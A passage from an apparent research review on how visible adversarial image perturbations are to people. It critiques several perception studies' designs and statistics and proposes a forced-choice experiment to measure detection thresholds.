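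Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations*, designed perturbations to change the activity of neurons in monkeys and checked whether people could see them. Fifty online observers saw two images for a tenth of a second each, with a grey screen between them, and reported whether they were identical. Half of the trials contained a difference, so guessing would give 50% correct. The observers scored 97.4% on trials with two obviously different pictures, which shows that they were paying attention, but only 51% for the smallest perturbation. That perturbation had an RMS change of only about 0.66 grey levels, whereas the two-JND limits of the universal attack allow up to 23.5.

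Results for larger perturbations differ widely between studies. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. They spotted most of the perturbed images when perturbations were limited to 4 grey levels, and over 80% when the limit was 8. But in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), viewers labelled only 27.4% of the images as perturbed when the limit was 8, and 42% when it was 16.

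The two studies used different attacks, pictures and tasks. In the bird study, each participant saw the same ten photographs in five versions, one clean and four perturbed, and could compare them. Four-fifths of the images were therefore perturbed, compared with half in the 2026 study. People who expect many perturbed images say "perturbed" more readily, whether or not they can see a perturbation.

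To separate sensitivity from this readiness, vision scientists combine the hit rate $H$, the share of perturbed images that people label correctly, with the false-alarm rate $F$, the share of clean images that they wrongly call perturbed:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. If people also call 40% of the clean images perturbed, a hit rate of 42% gives $d'=0.05$, which is almost no ability to distinguish the two. If they call only 5% of clean images perturbed, the same hit rate gives $d'=1.4$, and many of the perturbations are visible.

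The 2026 study also compared four attacks, all with a limit of 16 grey levels. Ten participants received 40 images, were told that half were clean, and had to choose the 20 that looked most perturbed. All 40 were perturbed. Participants chose 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from the study's own attack. Their choices show which attacks were more noticeable, but the 30% is not a detection rate, because participants had to leave out 20 images however obvious the noise was.

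Poorly chosen answer options can make a result impossible to interpret. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw pairs of face photographs and chose the first as perturbed, the second, or "both images are the same". With perturbations limited to 4 grey levels, they were right 35% of the time, which the paper equates with guessing among three options. But every pair contained a perturbed image, so a viewer who saw no difference and said so would score zero. The volunteers may have seen nothing and guessed, or they may have spotted about a third of the perturbations.

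*IAP* (2025) used similar options to test adversarial patches, which change only one area of a picture. The 28 participants, all with a background in machine learning, picked out 4.2% of its patches and 94.5% of those from an older method. The difference between the two methods is convincing, but the 4.2% figure, taken on its own, has the same weakness.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) has the most careful design. It tested attacks that make larger changes, such as altering an object's colour, with 346 online participants screened for colour vision and comprehension. An attack counted as imperceptible only if the average ratings of altered and real images differed by at most 0.2, a margin set in advance, and all six attacks failed this test. The test requires evidence that the ratings are similar, whereas an ordinary significance test is more likely to find "no difference"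 when the sample is small.

### A test that would settle the question

A forced-choice experiment avoids most of these problems, because an observer who sees nothing has to guess and the score for guessing is known. *Human perception in computer vision* (2017) describes one such experiment, from a database that Alam and colleagues published in 2014. Observers had to tell a noisy picture from two clean copies, and the experimenters found the noise level at which observers were right 75% of the time for each of 1,080 small images. The same method could be used to test adversarial perturbations.

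The experimenters would take a perturbation that obeys the frequency limits and show it at several scale factors, perhaps from 1/16 to 2. The range has to go far below one JND because Watson's error pooling suggests that a full perturbation may be 6 to 15 times too strong even when every coefficient is within its threshold. At the lowest factors, rounding to 8 bits would distort the perturbation, so the screen should show at least 10 bits per colour. With two images per trial, the share of correct answers at scale factor $s$ should follow a curve such as

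$$P(s)=1-\tfrac12\,2^{-(s/\tau)^b},$$

where $b$ sets the steepness and $\tau$ is the factor at which observers reach 75%. If $\tau$ is 1 or more, the frequency limits work as advertised for the average observer. If it is 0.2, they are five times too loose.

The experimenters should fix and report the display's brightness, its pixel density and the viewing distance, and repeat the test at half that distance. They should also test random noise with the same limits, to check whether adversarial patterns are easier to see than noise, and perturbations with equal limits for all frequencies, to measure what the thresholds contribute. Reporting $\tau$ for each observer would show whether people with sharp eyesight notice changes that the average person misses.

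The number of trials matters most when a study concludes that a perturbation is invisible. If observers are guessing, about 620 independent trials at one scale factor give an 80% chance of ruling out a true score of 55% or more. A score of 55% corresponds to seeing the perturbation one time in ten. Repeated answers from one person are not fully independent, so a real experiment would need more trials.

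The attack has to run on the same images at the same scale factors. The literature lacks its success rate at $s=\tau$, the point where people begin to notice the perturbation. A separate test should show each image without its original, as people normally see images. The attacker could probably use a larger scale factor in that test, but how much larger is unknown.
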